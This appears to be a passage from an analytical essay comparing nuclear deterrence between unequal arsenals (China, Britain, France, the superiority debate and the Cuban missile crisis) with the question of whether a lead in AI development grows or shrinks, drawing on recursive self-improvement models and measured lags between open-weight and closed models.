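A calculation shows why an attacker would struggle to be sure of destroying every Chinese missile. Suppose the attacker aims three warheads at each of 20 silos, and each warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target. On average only about half a missile survives, but there is a 42 per cent chance that at least one does. If there is also a 1 in 5 chance that China has hidden one more missile, the chance that something survives rises to 54 per cent. Secrecy about numbers and locations therefore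 gave China some protection without any extra weapons. However, the calculation overstates China's ability to retaliate, because a surviving missile could not be launched until its crew had fuelled it and fitted the warhead.

Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar, argues in *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (2007) that Chinese leaders kept a small arsenal because they thought the size and readiness of a nuclear force made little difference to deterrence. They wanted some means of retaliation, and saw little reason to pay for a larger force or accept the dangers of keeping it on alert. The book's title comes from a phrase used by Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who had overseen China's weapons programme.

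*China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, by Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros (2010), gives a similar account of the leaders' beliefs. Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping thought nuclear weapons were useful for deterring nuclear attack and resisting nuclear threats, but not for winning wars. It also emphasises organisation. A few top leaders controlled nuclear policy, the Cultural Revolution disrupted military planning, and officers had little opportunity to develop a nuclear strategy before the 1980s. Once they did, China gradually moved towards a force more likely to survive an attack, including mobile missiles.

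Poverty and technical difficulty also explain part of the delay. China's first missile submarine apparently never made a deterrent patrol, and its mobile intercontinental missile took decades to develop. But China could have deployed more weapons than it did. Kristensen and Korda note that it had the technology to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile from the early 1980s but did not use it until 2014. That delay continued through years of rapid economic growth, so it is better evidence for Lewis's explanation than the statements of leaders, who may have been presenting a constraint as a choice.

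### Were these states safe because of their arsenals?

The Soviet Union did not attack Britain or France during the Cold War, but it did not attack West Germany either, which was on the front line and had no nuclear weapons of its own. All three had American protection. If that protection alone gave a west European country a 98 per cent chance of avoiding attack, and a national nuclear force raised the chance to 99 per cent, decades of peace would be almost equally likely with or without the force. We can therefore infer very little from the peace about whether a national force helped.

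British governments argued that even if Soviet leaders concluded that the United States would not fight for Europe, they would still have to worry that Britain might decide to use its own nuclear weapons. De Gaulle made a similar argument for a French force. Both forces were most valuable if the alliance failed, and since it never did, the Cold War did not test them directly. Even France, which kept its distance from NATO, lay behind West Germany and the American troops stationed there.

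The British and French cases are better evidence of what a small force can do than of whether it prevented war. Britain was able to restore its ability to hit a defended city without matching the Soviet arsenal, although it needed American missiles and benefited from a treaty it had not signed. France, a medium-sized state, built submarines, missiles and warheads largely by itself and has sustained them for more than half a century.

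China is a better test than Britain or France because it had no ally to retaliate for it. Both superpowers considered attacking its nuclear programme, and the Soviet Union made threats during the 1969 border crisis, but neither attacked. At the time, China had few ways to hit Moscow and no way to hit Washington. But it had about 800 million people and an enormous army, and it was far from the United States and too large for the Soviet Union to occupy. Each superpower also had to consider how the other would react. In the 1970s, the United States came to value China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, which gave China some of the benefits of having an ally.

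China's survival is weak evidence for the threshold pattern. If Wu is right, China lacked a secure second-strike force for most of this period, so it was below the threshold that McNamara or even many advocates of minimum deterrence would have set. Either the real threshold is very low, as Bundy thought, or other things protected China, and the history is consistent with both explanations.

### The move away from small forces

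The Federation of American Scientists, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), says that only Russia and the United States see a need for more than a few hundred warheads, though many of the other nuclear states are adding to their stockpiles. Britain, France and China have all recently decided to allow or build larger forces.

In 2010, Britain planned to reduce its stockpile to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s. In 2021 it instead raised the ceiling from 225 to 260 and stopped publishing how many warheads it had deployed. Kristensen and Korda do not think the stockpile has grown yet, but they expect it to. In 2025 Britain also announced that it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement, which would give the Royal Air Force its first nuclear role since 1998. The aircraft would carry American bombs that remain in American custody, so this new role does not explain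 the higher ceiling. Better Russian missile defences are a more plausible reason, and would repeat the problem that led to Chevaline. If Britain decided to buy the aircraft partly because it doubted Washington, the purchase was an odd response, since it makes Britain more dependent on the United States.

France went further on 2 March 2026, when President Macron announced that he had ordered more warheads and that France would no longer disclose the size of its arsenal (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, 2026). CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* calls this the first increase since 1992. Macron gave four reasons: stronger defences, the rise of regional powers, possible coordination between adversaries, and the spread of nuclear weapons. He denied that France was entering an arms race, and repeated that it did not need an arsenal equal to its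 rivals'.

These reasons are mostly compatible with sufficiency. If an enemy's defences improve, France must launch more warheads, and preparing for two enemies at once could double the damage it must be able to inflict. In the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity*, the minister, Catherine Vautrin, mentions closer cooperation between Russia, North Korea and China but insists that France does not base the size of its arsenal on other countries' forces. But a government that keeps both its numbers and its scenarios secret can justify almost any increase this way, and outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

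Macron also proposed "forward deterrence", under which allies could take part in French nuclear exercises and France could temporarily send nuclear-capable aircraft to their territory. He named eight partners, including Britain, Germany and Poland. The French president would keep sole control of the weapons, and France would give no formal guarantee. Ifri, a French research institute, points out that dispersing the aircraft would make them harder to destroy. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) instead emphasises giving France's partners a greater stake in its deterrent and preventing proliferation. Governments have less reason to build their own nuclear weapons if they trust French protection.

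The idea that French security extends beyond French territory dates at least from the defence White Paper of 1972, according to Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen*, though later attempts to discuss it with other Europeans often achieved little. Doubt about American protection helps to explain the renewed interest. Macron said that recent American strategy documents showed a change of priorities and strongly encouraged Europe to take more responsibility for its own security. He did not give this as a reason for adding warheads, but he would have had diplomatic reasons to leave it out. France had also announced a year earlier that it would add two squadrons of nuclear-capable aircraft by 2035, so some of the new warheads may be for them.

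China's expansion is much larger. Its stockpile has more than doubled since 2019, when SIPRI estimated it at 290 warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though far fewer warheads. The US Defense Department reports that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields and begun almost continuous submarine patrols. China is also developing the ability to launch after detecting an attack but before the warheads arrive. According to the department, Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

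China's fear that an enemy could destroy its nuclear force in a first strike explains much of its buildup, since the silos, submarine patrols and early warning all make the force harder to destroy. Kristensen and Korda do not think China has put multiple warheads on the missiles in the new silos. A government trying to maximise the number of American weapons it could destroy would probably have done so. Kristensen and Korda also judge that protecting a second-strike capability is perhaps the most important reason for modernisation in all nine nuclear-armed states.

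China may also want its weapons for new purposes. A larger force could discourage American nuclear threats during a war over Taiwan, which might make Chinese leaders more willing to fight one with conventional weapons. China has been adding launchers for the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead and would be useful in a regional war. Its official policy has not changed, and in November 2025 the government repeated its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But if China adopted launch on warning, a false alarm could lead it to break that promise by mistake.

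Status is harder to test as a motive. Leaders who want China to be recognised as the equal of the United States might want an arsenal that looks comparable, and in September 2025 they displayed several new nuclear systems at a parade in Beijing. But countries also parade weapons bought for other reasons. China's choices after it completes its new silos, submarines and warning systems will be better evidence. If survivability is the main motive, growth should then slow unless American defences or conventional weapons improve again. Continued growth towards American numbers without such improvements would suggest that Chinese leaders want parity for its own sake.

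## What nuclear inferiority has cost

A state can be safe from conquest and still be harmed by having the weaker arsenal. It may have to back down in disputes with a stronger rival, or be unable to protect an ally. An enemy may attack it on a small scale, expecting it not to risk nuclear war over a limited loss. Britain, France and China could have suffered all of these harms and still survived, so their survival does not show how much inferiority harmed them.

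### Why the larger arsenal might win a crisis

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), the American political scientist Matthew Kroenig treats a crisis between nuclear-armed states as a contest in risk-taking, which strategists call brinkmanship. Each side lets the danger of war grow in the hope that the other will back down first. Kroenig argues that the state with the larger arsenal would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can tolerate more danger and tends to win, even when both sides could retaliate.

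Suppose winning the dispute is worth *V* to a state, backing down is worth nothing, and a nuclear war would cost it *C*. If the state stands firm, it faces a chance *r* of war and otherwise wins. Standing firm is worthwhile as long as

(1 − *r*)*V* − *rC* > 0, which means *r* < *V* / (*V* + *C*)

If *V* is 10 for both sides, a superior state that would lose 490 in a war can accept a risk of up to 2 per cent. An inferior state that would lose 990 can accept only 1 per cent, so it backs down first. But if the inferior state cares three times as much about the dispute, it can accept nearly 3 per cent, and the superior state backs down instead.

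The argument works only if leaders see a real difference between the two losses. If losing 50 cities seems no better to them than losing 100, *C* is the same for both sides and the extra warheads give no advantage. Jervis took roughly this view in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979–80).

### The statistical dispute

Kroenig tested his theory on crises between nuclear-armed states. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013), published in the same issue of the journal *International Organization*, examined whether nuclear weapons help a state force others to change their behaviour. Political scientists call this compellence, as opposed to deterrence, which means persuading others not to act.

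| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 crises, divided into 26 pairs of nuclear-armed states and entered from each side (52 entries), 1946–2001 | 210 military threats by states with and without nuclear weapons, 1918–2001 |
| Success | The state achieved its basic goals; compromise and stalemate count as failure | The target gave in to the demand |
| Result | Superior states succeeded 53% of the time, inferior states 15% | Threats by nuclear-armed states worked about 20% of the time, other threats 32% |

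Both results could be true, because most of the threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data did not involve two nuclear-armed states. A larger arsenal might help against another nuclear power even if nuclear weapons are useless for making demands on countries that lack them. Kroenig's data also include crises in which the winner only defended what it already had.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is that a state cannot use nuclear weapons to seize territory, and that carrying out a nuclear threat would harm it far more than losing most disputes would. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, sets out the opposing view that nuclear weapons give a state leverage even if it never mentions them.

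In an online debate that followed, Kroenig (2013) complained that Sechser and Fuhrmann's data made military weakness look like an advantage, which he took as a sign that the data were flawed. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) replied in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* that leaders of weak states often have good reasons to resist, such as building a reputation. They also criticized Kroenig for entering each pair of states twice, which they compared to an exit poll that records each voter once as voting for one candidate and again as voting against the other.

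Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, answered that one side's entry for a crisis does not determine the other's, because both sides can fail to get what they want. When he counted each crisis once, at least one superior state achieved its goals in 55 per cent of crises, and at least one inferior state did so in 20 per cent. Double counting therefore does not explain the pattern, but the pattern rests on only 20 crises.

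Some of these events support different conclusions depending on how one treats allies. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union prevailed over the United States, Britain and France. Kroenig compared arsenals country by country, so he counted the Soviet Union as superior to Britain and France. A crisis that the United States lost despite its nuclear superiority thus produced four entries in favour of his theory. When Sechser and Fuhrmann took alliances into account, the effect of superiority disappeared.

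Kroenig objected that allies do not always act together. In 1956 Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt to seize the Suez Canal, and the United States and the Soviet Union both pressed them to withdraw. American warheads clearly did not help Britain then. But the United States also withheld financial support while the pound was in trouble. Because this probably influenced the British government more than Soviet nuclear threats did, Suez is weak evidence about nuclear superiority under either method.

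*Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, 2013), a draft replication, reanalysed Kroenig's data. A coding error had grouped the 52 entries into 17 clusters instead of 26, which made his result look more certain than it was. In the original analysis, if superiority had no effect, chance would produce an association this strong about 3 times in 1,000. Correcting the error raised the figure to 39 in 1,000. A stricter adjustment for the small number of cases raised it to 72 in 1,000, above the usual cut-off of 50.

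Higgins and colleagues also proposed seven changes to the data. For example, Kroenig had recorded the 1969 border crisis between China and the Soviet Union as a Soviet victory, although Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island. If each change had even a 5 per cent chance of being right, the result no longer met a looser cut-off of 100 in 1,000. The result was already close to the cut-off, so this shows that the evidence is fragile, not that superiority has no effect.

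A second-strike capability was more consistently associated with success than superiority was, which fits the threshold pattern, but Higgins and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases. The side with the larger nuclear arsenal almost always had stronger conventional forces too, so it is hard to separate the two advantages in the data. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of Kroenig's later book, says that superior states are over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals. The raw percentages, 53 and 15, differ by a factor of only 3.5, so the higher ratio presumably comes from a statistical model and is only as reliable as that model.

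The data also leave out disputes that ended before they became crises. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, point out that states consider their military strength when deciding whether to enter a confrontation, so those that remain as a crisis escalates are likely to be similar in commitment and capability. Suppose a weaker state has ten disputes with a stronger one and gives way before a crisis begins in the six it cares about least. It stands firm in the other four and wins two. A list of crises would show two wins each, although the stronger state prevailed in eight of the ten disputes. Kroenig reports that his result holds after correcting for selection, but any such correction depends on assumptions about crises that never happened.

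The effect of superiority may also vary from crisis to crisis. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that crises follow different logics, which would explain why studies that use different cases and coding choices reach different conclusions.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing missiles in Cuba that could reach American cities. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded their removal. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed almost two weeks after the discovery. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

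The United States had about 25,000 nuclear warheads at the time and the Soviet Union about 3,300. The gap was wider for weapons that could reach the other superpower, though estimates vary: the United States had more than 3,000 and the Soviet Union perhaps 300. Khrushchev had only a few dozen intercontinental missiles. He later wrote that the missiles in Cuba would have helped to equalise the balance of power.

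During the Cuban missile crisis, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought American strategic superiority was a reason to be firm. He reminded McNamara of it and wrote that this was "no time to run scared". The Soviet Union then gave way on the main issue and agreed to withdraw its missiles from Cuba. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told an American official afterwards that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. Over the next decade the Soviet Union built enough missiles to reach rough parity.

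On the first day of discussions, McNamara said that the Joint Chiefs thought the missiles in Cuba changed the strategic balance "substantially", but his own view was "not at all". In 1982 he, Bundy and four other former officials wrote that the crisis had shown that nuclear superiority was insignificant when both sides could retaliate. They thought American conventional strength around Cuba had mattered more. By then McNamara and Bundy were campaigning for NATO to rely less on nuclear weapons, so their later testimony deserves some caution. His 1962 remark is better evidence, because Kennedy was recording the meeting secretly and McNamara was not defending his place in history.

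Kennedy's willingness to trade away the missiles in Turkey also suggests that nuclear superiority gave him limited comfort. He would have had less reason to make the trade if he had believed he could fight a nuclear war with tolerable losses. But Khrushchev may still have been more frightened than Kennedy was, which is all that Kroenig's theory requires. The United States had the larger nuclear arsenal, the stronger forces in the Caribbean and arguably more at stake so close to home. Each would have favoured it, and we cannot tell from a single crisis which was decisive.

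The Soviet Union had to withdraw its missiles from Cuba, where they might have improved its position. It did not lose territory or an ally, and the United States promised not to invade Cuba. If nuclear inferiority caused this setback, the harm to the Soviet Union was moderate, although both countries had run a serious risk of war before they reached a settlement.

### Was second-strike capability ever secure?

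The case for sufficiency assumes that the weaker side's weapons can survive an attack. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* summarises research that disputes how far governments ever accepted this. According to these studies, states have constantly tried to make their rivals' nuclear forces easier to destroy.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, emphasise improvements in accuracy and sensing. A standard approximation for the chance that one warhead destroys a silo is

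1 − 0.5^((*R*/*E*)²)

where *R* is the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo, and *E* is the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. If *R* and *E* are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. Halving *E* raises it to 94 per cent. To get the same improvement from a bigger explosion, the attacker would have to double *R*, which takes about eight times the explosive yield.

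Lieber and Press estimate in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that the chance of a warhead from an American submarine destroying a hardened silo rose from 9 per cent in 1985 to 80 per cent. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), they had modelled an American surprise attack on Russia and concluded that it had a good chance of destroying Russia's entire long-range arsenal. Their model assumed that Russian forces were at their usual peacetime readiness, with many submarines in port and many mobile missiles in garrison. A crisis would give Russia time to disperse them.

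Keeping weapons hidden also takes effort, because the other side searches for them. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), by Austin Long and Brendan Green, documents how American intelligence tried to locate Soviet submarines and mobile missiles during the Cold War. The US Navy listened for Soviet submarines with microphones on the seabed and sent its own submarines to follow them. In 1978 USS Batfish trailed a Soviet missile submarine for about six weeks. The Soviet Union later kept many of its submarines closer to home, where its navy could protect them, and built quieter ones.

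One submarine is much easier to track and destroy than a whole fleet. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines has only a 35 per cent chance of destroying all ten, if the chances are independent. Against a state with one submarine at sea, its chance is 90 per cent. American tracking was therefore probably never good enough to make an attack on the Soviet Union safe, but an enemy with similar skill could have disarmed a smaller power. Britain and France benefited because Soviet submarine detection was much worse than American.

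The research of Lieber, Press, Long and Green makes the nuclear threshold look less permanent than Waltz implied, but it does not show that a government could have launched a first strike without disaster. No American president judged a first strike safe enough to attempt. Even the studies that report the greatest capabilities allow that one could fail because of bad luck, faulty intelligence or an enemy that launched its missiles while under attack.

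### Why both superpowers kept seeking an edge

If second place was harmless, the superpowers wasted enormous sums trying to avoid it. One explanation for the spending is that military services and weapons designers wanted bigger budgets and more important missions. In the 1970s, for example, the Soviet Union deployed two intercontinental missiles, the SS-17 and the SS-19, that rival design bureaus had built for much the same job. Leaders also feared looking weak. Kennedy had campaigned in 1960 on a supposed missile gap, and he said after the Cuban crisis that appearances "contribute to reality".

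The strategic explanation is that superiority would have some value if deterrence failed. Cutting the warheads that reached Soviet cities from 800 to 400 would have saved more than 20 million lives, by American estimates. A government that expected a similar benefit for its own people could reasonably pay for better counterforce weapons without thinking that nuclear war was worth starting. Each side also wanted insurance against a breakthrough by the other. But the rival could not tell this insurance from preparation for a first strike, so it bought more weapons too.

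The United States tracked Soviet submarines in secret, which helps to distinguish between these explanations. Secret operations could not reassure voters or impress allies, so politics does not explain them well. The navy had its own reasons to like the work, but senior officials funded it for decades. At least some of them evidently thought that Soviet submarines could become vulnerable, which is evidence that they did not regard the nuclear competition as finished. It is less clear whether the advantage they sought would have gained them anything.

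### Limited attacks and the protection of allies

A small arsenal gives its owner few ways to answer a limited nuclear attack. If an enemy used a single nuclear weapon against a remote military base, a state with one submarine on patrol could attack the enemy's cities, which would invite the destruction of its own. It could instead fire a single missile, but this might reveal the position of the submarine that carries most of its deterrent, or it could do nothing. A state that also has bombers and land-based missiles can reply on a similar scale while its submarines stay hidden.

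This disadvantage may be smaller than it looks, because nobody knows how to keep a nuclear exchange limited. A proportionate reply gives the enemy a reason to stop, but the enemy may strike again instead. Small powers can also adapt. In the 1990s, Britain gave some of its Trident missiles a role in limited strikes, and France plans for a single nuclear warning strike.

Nuclear weapons also do not reliably prevent small conventional attacks, but this is not a cost of inferiority. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Only the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The attackers probably did not expect nuclear retaliation over the disputed territory, and a larger arsenal would hardly have made it more likely.

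Superiority has a clearer use in protecting allies. Suppose a country values an ally at 50 and would lose 950 in a nuclear war. Under the formula for standing firm, it can accept a 5 per cent risk of war on the ally's behalf. If counterforce weapons cut that loss to 450, it could accept 10 per cent, and its promise to defend the ally would be more believable. Britain and France never had enough weapons to reduce the damage a Soviet attack would do to them, so they had to persuade an enemy that they would accept ruin for another country.

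But a guarantor does not always need nuclear superiority. West Berlin was surrounded by East German territory, and the Soviet Union tried to force Western troops out of the city while its nuclear arsenal was clearly inferior to America's. After the Soviet Union reached parity, West Berlin stayed under Western protection until the Cold War ended. American troops in the city probably helped, because an attack would have killed some of them and made it harder for Washington to stay out. A small nuclear power can also station troops on an ally's territory, although it may have fewer to send.

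### How tolerable second place was

Inferiority was tolerable for a nuclear power that mainly wanted to keep what it had. No such state has lost its independence to a rival with more warheads, and even China in 1969, with a tiny arsenal, kept its troops on the disputed island. Inferiority was a greater handicap for a state that wanted to change something close to a stronger rival, as Khrushchev did in Cuba, or to protect distant allies. The crisis data are too limited to show how much greater, but they do not support the claim that superiority made no difference.

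Catching up was expensive as well. The Soviet Union reached parity by spending a far larger share of its economy on defence than the United States did. Even with parity, it did not gain West Berlin or keep its alliance in eastern Europe, and it still had the world's largest nuclear arsenal when it collapsed in 1991. Accepting second place would probably have cost less for a state whose weapons could already survive an attack. A state whose weapons an enemy could find had much more to fear, but hiding them was a better use of money than matching the enemy's numbers.

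## Whether an AI lead grows or shrinks

A nuclear power that fell behind could accept staying behind, partly because warheads do not help build more warheads. The American lead in 1962 did not help the United States build missiles faster, and the Soviet Union caught up within about a decade. But AI systems already do some of the work of building better AI systems. If that help is large enough, whoever is ahead also advances fastest, and the lead grows.

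The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", setting off an intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that what this might mean for rivals depended on how long the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence would take, compared with the gap between competitors. If the transition took a few weeks, a project several months behind would not have started it when the leader finished. If it took decades, several projects would probably be going through it at once, and none would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warned that self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all contest more likely.

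### Why a constant lag can hide a growing gap

Analysts usually express an AI lead as a frontier lag, which is how far in time a follower's best models trail the leader's. If the lag is *L* months and capability doubles every *d* months, the leader's models are 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower's. With a four-month lag and a four-month doubling time, they are twice as capable. If capability starts doubling every month and the lag stays at four months, they are 16 times as capable.

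However, nobody has a natural unit for capability. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which improve roughly linearly on the usual rating scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether the gap between two AI models is widening can also depend on the scale. For a security comparison, it is more useful to ask what the better model lets its owner do that the other doesn't, such as break into a particular network.

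A lag also describes past progress and doesn't measure how long the follower will need to catch up. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a comparison on a personal website, yaroslavvb (2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, matching an American model released 3.4 months earlier. When GLM-5.2 came out, the best American model had already reached 60. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 uses the term "forward-looking gap" for the time a follower would need to reach the current frontier, which for GLM's makers means getting from 51 to 60. If the leader took four months to make its latest gains and the follower improves at half the speed, the follower needs eight months to reach today's frontier.

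### How strong the feedback is

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides the feedback into three links. Research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models add to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output for a 1 per cent change in the input. If the product of the three elasticities is more than 1, progress keeps accelerating even without extra staff or computing power, and if it is less than 1, the acceleration dies away.

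They put the first link at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one number. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so the second link is 6.5. The feedback therefore sustains itself only if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

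Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent per point. Engineers at the American company Anthropic reported in early 2026 that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit, and 9 per cent compounded 16 times is roughly a factor of four. The researchers think the engineers very likely overestimated the effect, but also that the gain per point is rising. Their calculation is therefore evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration so far, but a poor guide to 2027.

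Feedback below the threshold still amplifies research effort. At 9 per cent, the product of the three links is about 0.56, so a 1 per cent rise in research effort leads indirectly to another 0.56 per cent, then 0.32 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. A company that adds chips and researchers would therefore eventually get more than twice as much progress from them as it would without AI help. But a follower with equally good AI gets the same multiplier. The lead grows only if the leader has better AI for its research or more computing power to run it.

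Shortages could weaken the loop. Testing new algorithms takes computing power, training takes data, and some improvements in algorithms help only in very large models. These obstacles would slow everyone, but a shortage of chips would hurt the competitor with the fewest chips most, so it might slow the race without shrinking the lead.

Ord emphasises another limit, the generation time, which is how long one round of the feedback loop takes. He proves that however large the improvement in each round, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. He thinks this very unlikely, because training a model or building a chip factory always takes some minimum time. He considers it plausible that progress would speed up as machines replaced human researchers, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off near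 some ceiling.

In an invented example of how this could affect a rivalry, each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last. The leader takes eight months to build its first new generation, four months for the second, two for the third, and one for each after that, until it reaches a ceiling of 1,024 times the starting capability. The follower goes through the same steps four months later.

| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage |
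|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 16 | 32 | 4 | 8 times |
| 20 | 512 | 32 | 16 times |
| 24 | 1,024 | 512 | 2 times |
| 25 | 1,024 | 1,024 | none |

The leader is at least eight times as capable as the follower for about eight months, and then the advantage disappears. The outcome therefore depends on whether the leader can do something lasting in those eight months. The follower might instead hit a lower ceiling, for example because it has worse chips, and never catch up.

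### How followers catch up

Unlike the follower in this example, real followers get a lot of help from the leader. They read published research, hire the leader's employees, steal secrets, and use other companies' open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. They can also question the leader's models as ordinary users and train their own models on the answers, which is loosely called distillation.

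Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether such methods can make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. Knowledge spreads quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies built models that reason step by step within months of OpenAI releasing its first. But a follower that learned the leader's methods on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with them. The leader can also copy the follower, and the best-paid researchers tend to move to the richest companies. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what the Chinese company DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

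Distillation helps the follower more than the leader, because only the follower has a better model to learn from. It also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 to smaller models, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. The copies are imperfect, particularly when they are small. R1 answered 71.5 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, while a copy of similar size scored 62.1 per cent and a much smaller copy scored 33.8 per cent. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold shortage of computing power, but not a tenfold one.

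A simple model combines growth and catching up. Let the leader's capability *A* grow at rate *a*. The follower's capability *F* grows at rate *f* through its own efforts, and the follower also closes the remaining gap at rate *m*:

d*A*/d*t* = *aA*

d*F*/d*t* = *fF* + *m*(*A* − *F*)

The follower's share of the leader's capability, *F*/*A*, then settles at *m*/(*m* + *a* − *f*) if the denominator is positive. The table uses this formula, with all rates per year.

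| Leader's growth advantage (*a* − *f*) | Easy copying (*m* = 1) | Difficult copying (*m* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 17% |
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 3 | 25% | 3% |

If both sides grow equally fast on their own, any copying eventually lets the follower catch up, though closing half the gap takes about eight months when the copying rate *m* is 1 and seven years when it is 0.1. If the leader grows faster, the follower never catches up, but it falls hopelessly behind only if copying is very difficult. How far behind it stays, proportionally, depends on how large the leader's growth advantage is compared with the copying rate, so a leader can pull away through secrecy alone, without an intelligence explosion.

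Secrecy lowers *m*. A company might keep its best model for internal use so that rivals can't learn from its answers. If AI systems took over most of the research, fewer people would know the important methods, so rivals would have fewer people to hire or bribe. But a company that does not sell its best model gives up income that could have paid for more chips. This lowers *a*, though a government could replace the lost income. A single theft of a model's parameters could also undo months of secrecy.

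In the model, secrecy that makes copying harder also lengthens the follower's lag. Suppose the leader's capability grows at a rate of 2, or about sevenfold a year, and the follower's own efforts give it a rate of 1. The follower settles about four months behind if copying is easy and about 14 months behind if it is difficult. A sustained increase in the measured lag would therefore be a warning that copying had become harder or that the leader was growing faster.

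### Measured lags

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes several estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, estimated the gap in hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The leading open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so these estimates are also a rough guide to how far China trails the United States.

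| Who trails whom, and on what | Period or date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open behind closed, general capability | January 2023 – October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open behind closed, general capability | January – May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind American, general capability | 2023–2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| Open behind closed, hacking | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |
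| Open behind closed, hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Open behind closed, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of resampled test results. This generous standard gives a lag of four months, and requiring the open model to have the higher score raises it to six. Epoch AI also warns that it may have underestimated the gap, because open models tend to do worse on tests their developers have not seen and because leading companies do not release all their best models.

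AISI gave the models 70 separate hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them in simulated computer networks, one of which required 32 steps in sequence that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used only a few networks and none had human defenders. It also cautions that open models had not yet reproduced the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

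Events later in the summer supported that caution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind on the most dangerous hacking skills. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones in key tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), and Amodei's estimate looked out of date. AISI and its American counterpart then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and failed at the hardest stages of turning software flaws into working attacks. Evidently, the lag in a dangerous skill can be much longer than the lag in general test scores.

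None of these measurements shows a leader pulling away. The average gap rose only from about 7 ECI points to 8 between Epoch AI's two general estimates, and the margin of error for the later figure runs from 7 to 11. AISI found that the hacking lag had shortened. Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two organisations used different tests, so the figure does not show that the lag has grown again.

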